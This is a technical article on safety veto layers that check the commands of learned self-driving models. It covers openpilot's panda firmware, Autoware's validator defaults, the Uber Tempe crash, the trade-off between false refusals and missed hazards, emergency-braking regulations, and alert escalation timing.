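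The production car Se describes is the Mercedes-Benz CLA. It runs NVIDIA's software at level 2, so the driver is the final fallback. The car has cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors but apparently no lidar, so bad light or a dirty lens could cause errors in both stacks at once. NVIDIA and Mercedes have announced a level 4 version for a future S-Class, and BYD, Geely, Isuzu and Nissan have adopted NVIDIA's vehicle design for level 4 programmes.

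Se noticed slight "ghost" braking, hesitation and excessive politeness during the ride. A passenger would feel a false refusal as ghost braking, but a cautious model could also cause it. Identifying which stack caused the braking would require the car's logs.

The published run times for Alpamayo don't apply to the CLA. Se explains that the open Alpamayo models are large research models that developers use to train smaller ones for cars. NVIDIA warns that the open models lack redundant safety mechanisms and are not a complete driving system.

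### openpilot's safety firmware

openpilot steers and controls speed in ordinary cars whose owners have fitted it. Its developer, comma.ai, moved to end-to-end models in 2021. *openpilot 0.11* introduced a model trained entirely in a simulation that is itself a neural network. The safety rules are in a separate program called panda, which *Welcome to panda* describes as running on its own microcontroller, with safety logic specific to each vehicle.

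comma.ai's *Safety* page sets two main requirements. The driver must always be able to retake control immediately with the brake pedal or the cancel button. The car must also never change its path too quickly for the driver to react.

To meet the first requirement, panda keeps a yes-or-no value named `controls_allowed`. According to *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, turning on cruise control sets it to yes, and cancelling cruise control or pressing the brake sets it to no. While the value is no, panda stops openpilot's control messages from reaching the network that connects the car's electronics. The rule doesn't depend on a camera or any understanding of the road, so even a badly wrong driving model cannot affect it.

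Limits on steering and acceleration serve the second requirement and follow two international standards for driver assistance, ISO 11270 and ISO 15622. At the maximum steering the limits allow, the car takes 0.9 s to move 1 m sideways, a steady sideways acceleration of about 2.5 m/s². A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m on each side, so a driver would have roughly 0.8 s to react before the car crossed the line. An attentive driver with hands on the wheel may manage that, but one looking at a phone will not, so openpilot also monitors the driver's attention.

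The limits differ between cars. One published version of the code for Toyotas permits acceleration up to 2.0 m/s² and braking up to 3.5 m/s², though openpilot uses at most 1.5 m/s² of acceleration. The steering torque openpilot commands may not exceed 1,500 in the car's own units, or differ by more than 350 from the torque the steering motor is delivering.

openpilot normally trims its own commands to stay within such limits. If one exceeds them anyway, because of a software fault for example, panda discards the message. It doesn't reduce the value to the nearest permitted one and has no fallback manoeuvre of its own. If the faulty messages continue, the car loses the assistance and the driver has to take over. That is acceptable at level 2, where a driver is supposed to be watching, but the same design would be dangerous in a car without one.

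The limits also cover only the car's controls, not the road ahead, so accelerating towards 60 km/h at 1.5 m/s² in the running example breaks none of panda's rules. The braking limit can even prevent a safe stop. At 3.5 m/s² and with the example's 0.3 s delay, a car at 50 km/h needs 31.7 m to stop, even without the 2 m margin. It would still be moving at about 17 km/h after the 28.5 m available. The driver, or the car's own emergency braking, would have to supply the extra braking. comma.ai accepts this because a car that brakes hard for no reason is also dangerous, and the driver can always brake harder.

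Anyone can modify openpilot, so comma.ai prohibits modified versions from weakening driver monitoring or the limits on steering and acceleration. Developers who change the safety code must keep and pass all the safety tests and give up the openpilot name. The penalty for breaking these rules is a ban from comma.ai's servers, but people can still drive with the modified code.

### Autoware's command checks

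Autoware is a platform that companies and researchers adapt to their own vehicles, so a particular vehicle's settings may differ from the defaults. The defaults still matter because they stay in effect unless a team changes them.

In Autoware, a plan validator checks each path, a command gate limits the control values calculated from it, and a fail-safe module stops the vehicle when something goes wrong. The developers keep validation separate from planning because the planning modules are meant to be replaced, and the validator can maintain a minimum level of safety when they change.

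**The plan validator** has loose limits by default. These are some of the values for its check on a path's shape:

| What the validator checks | Default limit | What still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways acceleration | 9.8 m/s² | At 50 km/h, a bend with a radius of 20 m |
| Acceleration and braking | 9.8 m/s² | Braking at about the limit of ordinary tyres |
| Curvature | 2.0 per metre | A bend with a radius of 0.5 m |
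| Gap between planned and actual speed | 100 m/s | A plan that is 300 km/h too fast |
| Sideways distance from the car to the path | 100 m | A path along a parallel street |
| Sideways jump from one path to the next | 0.5 m | Small corrections |

Most of these limits would catch corrupted data but not bad driving. The check on sideways jerk, meaning how quickly sideways acceleration changes, has a stricter limit of 7.0 m/s³ but a gap in its calculation. The full formula in Autoware's documentation is

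$$j = v^3\,\frac{d\kappa}{ds} + 3v^2 a\,\kappa$$

where $v$ is speed, $a$ is acceleration along the path, $\kappa$ is curvature and $s$ is distance along the path. The software leaves out the first term, which describes how quickly the bend tightens. At constant speed $a$ is zero, so the calculated jerk is zero however sharply the path swerves.

The validator publishes most paths that fail its checks, but not those that jump sideways or along the road. Instead, it sends the last valid path with a "soft stop", which brakes at 1.0 m/s² and builds up at only 0.3 m/s³. Stopping from 50 km/h this way takes about 120 m. If a planner detects the stopped obstacle late, and its new path jumps 0.6 m sideways to avoid it, the validator would return the car to the old path. A car travelling at that speed with 28.5 m to go would reach the obstacle at about 48 km/h unless another check intervened. The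 soft stop suits cases where the planner's output becomes erratic on an empty road.

A developer who wants a different response should test the setting before relying on it, because Autoware's page on the validator has two lists of the options that disagree. Option 1 stops publishing paths according to one list, but publishes the last valid path according to the other.

The validator's collision checks cover junctions and vehicles approaching from behind, but they aren't designed for a stopped obstacle straight ahead on an open road. Autoware relies on its planner for that, and then on a separate emergency braking check. This check is on by default and uses raw sensor points. Autoware's developers describe it as the last safety layer, which must work even if the car's main perception fails.

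**The command gate** applies the final limits on speed, acceleration, steering and the rate at which they change. Autoware's *vehicle_cmd_gate* allows different limits at different speeds, and a separate set for when the car switches into automated driving. The documentation page lists these settings without default values. The gate publishes a signal whenever it limits a command. The developers treat frequent limiting as a sign that the controller needs tuning, so a team can use the signal to find faults upstream.

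A separate monitor in Autoware checks how often commands arrive. The normal rate is about 33 a second, but the monitor warns only below 5 a second and reports an error only below 1 a second or after a full second without a command. At 50 km/h the car travels 14 m in that second, so the vehicle's own emergency stop for late commands needs a much shorter time limit.

The fail-safe module takes over when Autoware detects a fault. It can make a comfortable stop, an emergency stop or a pullover to the roadside, but the pullover is off by default, according to Autoware's *Fail-safe*. A comfortable stop can turn into an emergency stop, but not the reverse. The default version also has no working takeover request, so a team building a car that hands control back to a driver has to add one.

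Some of the numbers for this last stage come from older documentation and may have changed. According to Autoware's *mrm handler*, the handler orders an emergency stop after 0.5 s without a message about which driving modes are available. The fail-safe page specifies "as much deceleration as possible" for this stop, but *mrm emergency stop operator*, from a developer's copy of the Autoware documentation, lists a default of only 2.5 m/s². Braking at that rate from 50 km/h takes 39 m, more than the distance to the obstacle in the running example. A team should measure how its own vehicle responds to the emergency stop command.

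The validator's default settings matter more now that Autoware includes a learned planner. Autoware's *Architecture 2.0* describes a design in which several planners propose paths, a safety gate removes the unsafe ones and a ranking step picks the best of the rest. In version 2.0.0, users can switch on the learned planner, but the software doesn't yet launch the safety gate or the ranking step. Instead, it post-processes the learned planner's first path and sends it to the validator, which by default lets most faulty paths through.

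The new gate will help with some errors. Autoware's *Detailed architectural interface* lists built-in checks for vehicle limits, boundaries the car must not cross, traffic lights and crosswalks. It lists no general check for collisions with other vehicles or obstacles, so a developer would need to add one. The learned planner also produces only one path at a time by default. If the gate refused that path, the only alternative would be a simple backup planner that follows the middle of the lane, which doesn't help when the lane is blocked.

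### The dispute over end-to-end driving

Waymo wrote its August 2026 post partly to counter the idea that better AI offers a shortcut to self-driving. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that "pure" end-to-end driving does not meet the safety standard Waymo needs for a fleet of its size. Thirumalai argued that even the largest models hallucinate and that a car cannot try again after a bad answer.

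Waymo named no competitors, but Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies going further towards networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. It reports that the three consider such systems capable of humanlike reasoning. The article includes no reply from them and doesn't say whether their cars run a separate check.

Much of the disagreement is over the word "pure". Waymo trains its own model end to end, meaning that it uses errors in the final driving output to correct every part of the network. But it rejects relying on a single network with no readable intermediate outputs and no separate check. openpilot and NVIDIA's system both combine an end-to-end model with separate rules, so a vehicle can use such a model and still have a veto layer.

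There is a good case for end-to-end models. Engineers can inspect and test each module of an older system separately, but Se points out that each module passes on a simplified picture of the road, so the planner never receives what the others discarded. Waymo also found that the many specialized modules in its early software became impossible to maintain as the company grew. A veto layer built from hand-written rules could bring back some of that brittleness.

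Waymo's argument from hallucination also applies to its own validation layer if that layer relies on learned components. The argument best supports checks that use fixed rules and perceive the road independently of the driving model. Such checks don't need readable outputs from the driving model, because a separate detector can measure the distance to an obstacle directly. Readable outputs are more useful for checking compliance with traffic rules, which requires identifying the car's lane or interpreting a sign.

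Waymo has by far the most driverless experience behind its view, but it has not released the tests in which pure end-to-end systems fell short. It compares its cars' record with that of human drivers, not with that of cars that use a different design. Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would favour Waymo because of its long head start.

Refusal rates would help settle the question, but none of the Waymo, NVIDIA, openpilot or Autoware documents described here gives one. Without these rates, nobody outside the companies can tell whether a layer intervenes once a day or once a year, or how many of its refusals were necessary. Autoware's users can at least count refusals themselves, since the software reports both failed path checks and limited commands.

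## Setting how readily the vehicle refuses

A veto layer makes a false refusal when it blocks a safe command and misses a hazard when it lets an unsafe one through. With the same sensors and software, most changes that reduce one error increase the other. A layer that refused every command would never miss a hazard, but it would also keep the car parked.

### Three settings that move the balance

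**The threshold** sets how close to danger a command may come. In the running example, the threshold depends partly on the 1.5 m that the layer subtracts from the measured distance. Suppose the measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 m:

| Allowance subtracted | Chance that the true gap is shorter than the layer assumes | Highest permitted speed with a reading of 30 m |
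|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 1 in 6 | 59.2 km/h |
| 1.0 m | 1 in 44 | 58.6 km/h |
| 1.5 m | 1 in 740 | 58.0 km/h |
| 2.5 m | 1 in 3.5 million | 56.8 km/h |

The last metre of allowance lowers the vehicle's speed by about 1 km/h and makes a dangerous overestimate almost 5,000 times rarer. The true benefit is smaller, because real sensors also produce occasional large errors that a bell curve leaves out. Extra margin at the sides restricts the vehicle more. A car 1.8 m wide has 0.6 m on each side in a 3 m gap between parked vans, so a side margin of 0.7 m would prevent it from using that street.

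**The prediction horizon** is how many seconds ahead the layer checks for conflicts. It should cover at least the time the car needs to stop, which is 2.6 s at 50 km/h with the example's brakes. A cyclist who can accelerate sideways at 1 m/s² could move 0.5 m in one second and 3.4 m, almost a full lane, in 2.6 s. A layer that checks the worst case over 2.6 s would therefore refuse a command to pass a cyclist in the next lane. With a one-second horizon it would allow the pass, but it would react too late to the rare cyclist who swerves. One compromise is to release the throttle for conflicts that are far off and uncertain, and to brake hard only for near ones.

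**The number of agreeing readings** has the largest effect. Suppose each sensor has a 1 in 100,000 chance per check of reporting an obstacle that isn't there, and fails to detect 1% of real obstacles. With ten checks a second and sensors that fail independently, the results are:

| The layer refuses when an obstacle appears to | Average time between false refusals | Real obstacles missed |
|---|---|---|
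| The only sensor | 2.8 hours | 1% |
| Either of two sensors | 1.4 hours | 0.01% |
| Both of two sensors | 280,000 hours | 2% |
| At least two of three sensors | 93,000 hours | 0.03% |

For a car with two sensors, the safer choice is to use the shorter of the two distance readings, which is the rule in the second row. Requiring two of three sensors to agree greatly reduces both kinds of error compared with a single sensor, but only if the three fail for different reasons.

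### Why nearly all refusals can be false

Ten checks a second make 36,000 an hour. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false refusal, the layer makes 0.36 false refusals an hour, or one about every 2.8 hours. Suppose the driving model proposes an unsafe command once in 1,000 hours and the layer always catches it. The share of refusals that are warranted is then

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.36} \approx 0.28\%$$

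So a check that is right 99,999 times in 100,000 on safe commands produces about 360 false refusals for each warranted one. For half of the refusals to be warranted, the chance of a false refusal would have to fall to 1 in 36 million per check. Checking more often at the same error rate per check produces more false refusals. A layer that runs every 0.03 s makes 120,000 checks an hour and would refuse a safe command every 50 minutes on average.

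This calculation assumes that each check is independent, but sensor errors often persist. A reflection from a metal sign can last as long as the sign is in view. If every false reading came in a run of 20 checks, the same error rate per check would produce one false refusal every 56 hours, but each would last 2 s. Braking at 6 m/s² for a single check slows the car by 2 km/h, which passengers might not notice. Braking for 2 s slows it from 50 to 7 km/h. A developer therefore needs to record how many false refusals occur and how long each lasts, because the error rate per check doesn't show either.

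Requiring several bad readings in a row from one sensor, the most obvious remedy, also works poorly because errors persist. If errors were independent, requiring two readings would almost eliminate false refusals. When errors come in runs of 20, even requiring ten readings would not prevent any episodes, though it would shorten each one to 1.1 s. It would also delay braking for a real obstacle by 0.9 s.

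### The Uber crash in Tempe

Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, built a delay of this kind into its test cars. On the night of March 18, 2018, one of them killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

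The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 72 km/h with an operator in the driver's seat. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 s before impact, when she was roughly 110 m away. With the brakes of the running example, a car at that speed needs about 41 m to stop. The software spent most of the remaining time changing its classification of her:

| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
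|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
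| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane and directly in its path |

Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore kept treating a person walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history of movement. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk, though Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met such people.

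At 1.5 s before impact, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 s, it could no longer do so and recognised an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. The software then began what Uber called action suppression, holding back the brakes for one second, or until the operator took over, while it verified the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently without need. The car travelled about 19 m in that second, and the software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

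After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision within the same limits of 7 m/s² and 5 m/s³. By definition, an emergency required braking beyond those limits, and waiting usually increases the braking needed. Otherwise, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, but would not brake hard to reduce the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 s before the car hit her.

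The operator looked down towards her phone for about five seconds and looked up about one second before impact. She took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 s before the car struck the pedestrian at 63 km/h, and braked 0.7 s after impact. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

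Removing the one-second delay alone would not have stopped the car in time. The build-up of braking was capped at 5 m/s³, so the car needed 1.4 s to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s². If it had started braking 1.2 s before the crash, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 56 km/h, according to a rough calculation that ignores brake delay and assumes she stayed in its path. With the 20 m/s³ cap that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h.

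The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritise two sets of commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with the factory system on and the driver doing nothing. The system braked 1.4 s before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision in 17 of them. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to less than 16 km/h. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so they probably overstate the system's performance. They still show a flaw in Uber's rule. Braking can prevent a collision with a moving person even when the car can't stop in time, because slowing down can give the person time to walk clear, as it did in the 17 successful runs.

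Uber later left the factory braking on, kept each object's history when its classification changed, and allowed for people crossing the road anywhere. It shortened the delay in stages and then removed it. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop.

Before the crash, Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. A delay that prevents false alarms appears to work on every trip without an emergency, but engineers can't learn from those trips how much harm it could do in an emergency.

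### Unneeded braking on public roads

Drivers' complaints show that false activations also occur in ordinary cars with automatic emergency braking, which works much like a veto layer acting on a human driver. In July 2026, NHTSA closed a 2022 investigation into unexpected braking by 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). NHTSA's reason for closing it does not establish that the cars had braked correctly. Overdrive's *AEBs ready for prime time?* describes how NHTSA also investigated an estimated 250,000 Freightliner and Western Star trucks after drivers reported braking with no obstacle ahead.

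The European reports are more worrying. Brussels Signal's *Another state launches probe into driver-assisted systems after reports of ‘phantom breaking’* (2026) describes investigations in several countries into violent, unexplained braking that had already led to rear-end collisions. One case involved a Peugeot 208 travelling at about 120 km/h on a French motorway. France told a United Nations working party on vehicle rules that its market surveillance authority had received hundreds of reports, according to UNECE's *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025).

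These complaint counts cannot be converted into a rate per hour or per kilometre because they don't include the distance driven. Many drivers who experience a brief false activation never report it, and others report a correct activation as false because they did not see the hazard.

Even with full recordings, it can be hard to tell whether an activation was necessary. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (Betschinske and Peters, 2025) points out that a simulation can be run with and without the braking to see whether a crash follows. A recorded drive shows only one outcome. If the car braked and no crash followed, the braking may have been unnecessary or may have prevented a crash.

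### What the braking rules test

The US standard for automatic emergency braking in cars and other light vehicles limits both errors. Under eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, a car must avoid hitting a stopped vehicle from any speed between 10 and 80 km/h without help from the driver. It must also pass two tests for false activation at 80 km/h, one driving over a steel plate like those that cover holes at roadworks and the other driving between two stationary vehicles 4.5 m apart. The system fails either test if it adds 0.25 g or more, about 2.5 m/s², to any braking by the driver.

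A system that braked at 2.4 m/s² for no reason would therefore pass, even though this would slow the car by almost 9 km/h in one second. The tests also take place in daylight on a dry road, with no bridge or sign overhead. Testers run each test with and without the driver braking. Each approach lasts about 5 s, so at ten checks a second, a set of four runs covers about 200 checks. If its errors were random, a layer that falsely refused a command every 2.8 hours would pass all four runs 99.8% of the time. The tests can catch a system that always mistakes a steel plate for a car, but they provide very little evidence about rare errors.

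Under current law, the standard applies to vehicles made from September 1, 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving those dates to 2031 and 2032. The extension is still a proposal open to comment, although the headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* makes it sound settled. NHTSA says that 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, and it is asking for data on false activations. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposal an "unnecessary delay".

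Carmakers have argued that the stricter standard will cause more unneeded braking (Boigon, 2024, *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say*). The argument is sound for a given set of sensors, because to stop from 80 km/h without contact, a car has to begin braking while the driver ahead may still move away. Better sensors weaken the argument, so the dispute is partly about cost.

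UN Regulation No. 152, the equivalent rule in many other countries, also includes an assessment of false reactions. The UN revised it in an amendment that took effect in September 2021, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152*. After the French presentation, the working party set up a group to improve the rules. The group's tasks include investigating false activations, and it plans to have a draft regulation in January 2028 and formally submit it that September, according to UNECE's *AEBS2 informal group status report to GRVA*. UNECE also reports that OICA, the international carmakers' organisation, warned the working party that wider tests could increase false activations.

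### Rear-end crashes and drivers who switch the system off

The risk of being hit from behind depends mainly on how much speed the car loses. If the following driver brakes equally hard after a reaction time of 1.5 s, the gap shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by 1.5 s. A false refusal that brakes at 6 m/s² for 0.1 s shrinks the gap by 0.9 m, while one that lasts 2 s shrinks it by 18 m. At 50 km/h, a car following one second behind has a gap of only 13.9 m, so it would crash in the 2 s case but not in the 0.1 s case.

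In Uber's records for September 2016 to March 2018, the NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents involving test cars in autonomous mode, not including the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The count doesn't establish how often the test car had braked unnecessarily, and drivers also run into cars that stop for good reasons.

A false refusal can also do harm later if it leads the driver to switch the system off or ignore its alerts. The US standard will largely prohibit off switches, with exceptions such as police vehicles and towing, and emergency braking must normally come back on each time the car starts. UNECE's *Proposal for Supplements to the original text and 01 series of amendments* (2026) would require at least two deliberate actions by the driver in cars where switching off stability control also disables emergency braking.

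OICA reminded the working party that a driver can suppress unwanted braking by pressing the accelerator. This override is useful when the car brakes for no reason on a motorway, but dangerous if the driver presses the wrong pedal, or is impatient and has not seen the obstacle. In a car with a veto layer, the override should apply only to that braking event and leave the layer on.

People can also deliberately create false hazard signals to make a machine stop, so false refusals may still be common on the road even if accidental ones are rare.

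### Choosing thresholds by the cost of each error

Let $p$ be the probability that a command is unsafe, $C_m$ the cost of a missed hazard and $C_f$ the cost of a false refusal. Refusing costs less on average when

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

In the base-rate example, there are 360 false refusals for each warranted one, so the layer is worth having if a missed hazard does more than 360 times as much harm as a false refusal. A serious crash is clearly worse than 360 light touches of the brake. But if every false refusal were a hard stop on a freeway, and one in 300 led to an equally serious rear-end crash, the layer would cause 1.2 crashes for each one it prevented.

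A developer can choose the thresholds as follows:

1. **Estimate the cost of each fallback.** Releasing the throttle in town costs a few seconds, while a hard stop on a freeway can injure people. Each fallback needs its own threshold. Only the ratios between the costs matter, so they need not be in money.

2. **Measure both errors at several settings.** Count episodes instead of checks, and record the speed lost in each. For missed hazards, Or proposes a strict definition under which approving a command on insufficient evidence is a failure even if the command turns out to be safe. Without it, a layer can build up a good record through luck.

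3. **Set a ceiling on missed hazards first.** Otherwise, complaints about unneeded braking, which arrive every day, will gradually push the threshold in the dangerous direction.

4. **Choose the cheapest setting below the ceiling.** In this invented example, the model proposes one unsafe command per 1,000 hours, a missed hazard costs 1,000 units, and the ceiling is 0.1 missed hazards per 1,000 hours:

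| Setting | False refusals per 1,000 h | Missed hazards per 1,000 h | Total cost if a false refusal costs 1 unit | Total cost if it costs 50 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 360 | 0.01 | 370 | 18,010 |
| Medium | 36 | 0.05 | 86 | 1,850 |
| Loose | 4 | 0.4 | 404 | 600 |

The medium setting is best when false refusals do little harm. When they do a lot of harm, the loose setting results in the least harm overall but exceeds the ceiling. The developer should then make the fallback gentler where there is room, so that a false refusal does less harm.

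5. **If no setting is acceptable, improve the evidence or reduce the speed.** More accurate sensors can reduce both errors. So can driving more slowly: at 30 km/h, the example car stops in 1.7 s instead of 2.6 s, and the cyclist in the next lane can move only 1.4 m sideways in that time. Adding a delay before braking, as Uber did, reduces false refusals at the expense of the emergencies for which the layer exists.

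6. **Repeat the measurements whenever the model changes.** If a better model proposes an unsafe command once in 10,000 hours instead of once in 1,000, the warranted share of refusals falls from 0.28% to 0.028%, although the layer is exactly the same. The layer now prevents a tenth as many crashes for the same number of false refusals, so a threshold that was right for the old model may be too strict for the new one.

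## Deciding whom to alert and when to escalate

Most refusals need no human response. In the base-rate example, about 360 of every 361 refusals were false, and a driver who heard a chime for each one would soon ignore the chimes. A vehicle therefore needs a second set of rules to decide which few refusals to report to people. These rules run alongside the fallback and must never delay it. In Tempe, Uber's verification delay held up the brakes.

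### Four questions before an alert

Usually nobody needs to be told about a refused command, because the veto layer accepts the model's next command a tenth of a second later and nobody in the car has felt anything. The car should log such refusals so that engineers can count them. A person needs to know if the car brakes or swerves noticeably, if the layer has refused something that person asked for, or if the car cannot continue.

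Whom to alert also depends on who can act. At level 2 that is the driver, and at level 3 it is the person who must answer a takeover request, whom the UK government's *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge* calls the "user-in-charge". A robotaxi passenger cannot drive the car, so a takeover request would only frighten them. A remote operator can advise the car, but only after a delay.

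An alert that asks someone to act is useful only if they have time to respond. In the running example, a car holding 50 km/h would use up its 28.5 m of clearance in about 2 s, but a driver who has been reading typically needs about 6 s to take over. An alert can't prevent that collision, so the vehicle must brake automatically, and any message concerns what happens afterwards.

The designer must also decide what the car does if nobody answers. People fall asleep, wear headphones or freeze, so every request needs a time limit and a default action that is safe without a reply. The car must make the request early enough that it can still take the default action safely when the time runs out.

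### A state machine for refusals

The state machine below is a set of six conditions, called states, with rules for moving between them. Its 4 s and 10 s limits come from the UN rules for automated lane keeping. The other times are starting values that a developer would have to test.

| State | The vehicle enters it when | Timer and next step |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The layer refuses any command | The episode closes after 2 s without another refusal |
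| Notice (a silent icon or short text) | Occupants will feel the fallback, or the layer has refused a person's request | Clears 5 s after normal driving resumes |
| Warning (sound or vibration) | A supervising driver must act, or must keep off the accelerator | Clears 2 s after the cause has gone |
| Takeover request | No command has passed for 3 s, or the car is nearing the edge of its permitted area, and someone on board can drive | Grows stronger within 4 s and leads to a stop after 10 s |
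| Stop | Nobody has answered a takeover request, or the car cannot continue and nobody on board can drive | Ends when the car is stationary |
| Outside help | The car has stood still for 20 s and cannot continue, or someone may be hurt | Remote operator first, or emergency services at once for a likely injury |

The car can skip alert states. For instance, a driverless car never issues a takeover request. The alert states control only the messages and the decision to end the trip. The veto layer brakes if the clearance runs out, regardless of the alert state.

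The veto layer should group refusals with the same cause into one episode, with one alert at a time. It can treat two refusals as having the same cause if the refused commands broke the same limit, involved an object in roughly the same place, and came less than 2 s apart. Matching objects by position is safer than matching them by classification, which can change several times a second. A second obstacle elsewhere opens a new episode, so grouping cannot hide it.

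Withdrawing an alert takes more care than escalating one. A notice or warning can clear by itself, but a takeover request should stay active until the driver has control or the car has begun its stop. The driver may be halfway through taking over when the cause disappears, and cancelling the request at that moment would leave it unclear who is driving.

### The running example, with one refusal and with ten

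Suppose the model runs every 0.1 s and corrects its error on the next run. It first commands 60 km/h, and the layer refuses and holds 50 km/h. At 0.1 s, with 27.1 m of usable clearance left, the model outputs a stop command that needs braking of 4.6 m/s², and the layer allows it. The refusal goes into the log, and the episode closes 2 s later. The passengers get a notice because they will feel the braking, although they would have felt almost the same braking if the model's first command had been correct.

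Now suppose the model asks for 60 km/h ten times in a row:

| Time | What the car does | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The layer refuses the first command and holds 50 km/h | None, log only |
| 0.45 s | The spare clearance is gone after five refusals, and the layer brakes at 6 m/s² | Notice for passengers, warning for a level 2 driver |
| 0.9 s | The layer refuses the tenth command and keeps braking | No new alert |
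| 3.1 s | The car comes to a stop with its safety margin intact | Depends on the model's later commands |

The level 2 driver gets a warning at 0.45 s because pressing the accelerator could override the braking. If the eleventh command is sound, the episode needs no further alert. If the model is still commanding acceleration into the obstacle after 3 s, the car cannot continue by itself. A level 3 car then issues a takeover request, while a level 4 car stays where it is and contacts a remote operator after 20 s.

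Escalation should depend on how long the cause has lasted, how much clearance is left and whether the car can still continue. It should not depend on the number of refusals, which is a poor measure of danger. If a layer checks a repeated command every 0.03 s, the tenth refusal comes 0.27 s after the first. With a model that produces a command every 0.1 s, it comes after 0.9 s, and with one that takes 717 ms, after about 6.5 s. A rule that warned the driver after ten refusals would therefore act almost instantly in the first car and long after the point of collision in the last. It would also treat ten trims of an uncomfortable steering command as more serious than one refusal to drive at a pedestrian.

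### Timing under the UN rules

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways at up to 130 km/h. The system's takeover request, called a transition demand, must begin with a visual signal plus sound or vibration. Within 4 s the request must grow stronger and, if the car is moving, include vibration. If the driver has not responded, the car may begin to stop, but no earlier than 10 s after the request started. It switches on its hazard lights and aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s². The driver can still take over during the stop. Once stationary, the car must not move off without manual input.

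The 10 s minimum does not apply to severe failures, for which the vehicle may stop immediately. The manufacturer must declare in advance which failures count as severe, and it would be sensible to include a driving model that produces no acceptable command. For other failures, the request must start as soon as the system detects the problem. A developer using the 3 s limit above would therefore have to show that the system needs those 3 s to tell a persistent failure from a brief one.

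At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 m in 10 s and another 163 m while braking to a stop at 4 m/s². For an event the car knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must therefore issue the request at least 524 m away at that speed to be able to stop in time.

The regulation treats sudden hazards separately. Braking harder than 5 m/s² counts as an emergency manoeuvre, which requires a visual signal to the driver but no takeover request. The system continues driving once the danger has passed. This supports the division used in the state machine, where the car deals with the obstacle and involves the driver only if it cannot continue.

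The regulation also requires the system to confirm that the driver is available to respond, based on at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 s. If the system cannot confirm this, it must give a distinctive warning and issue a takeover request within 15 s of starting that warning. It must also issue a request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second.

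At level 2, the timers start when the driver's attention lapses. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets these latest times for a driver who looks away from the road at more than 10 km/h and does not look back:

| Time since the driver looked away | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| 5 s | Ask the driver to look at the road |
| 8 s | Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration |
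| 13 s | Tell the driver to take direct control |
| 18 s | Begin a safe stop |

The sequence is slower when the driver's hands are off the wheel. The system must issue the first request within 5 s, or within 10 s if the driver is watching the road. It must strengthen the request within another 10 s and begin a stop within 10 s after that. These limits come from the original 2024 text, and the sequence can start at any stage. A veto layer that needs the driver immediately can therefore go straight to the demand for direct control, and it should, because a car at 50 km/h travels 250 m in 18 s.

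One clause requires the system to tell the driver when it suppresses a lane change, using a visual signal and either sound or vibration. A level 2 car must therefore report some refusals to the driver rather than just log them, even if nothing dangerous happened.

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules are UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel global technical regulation. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article from the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the rules distinguish systems that need a "fallback user" from systems that do not. A system with a fallback user must check that this person is ready before it hands over control. If the person is missing or does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition",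 similar to the minimal risk condition described earlier.

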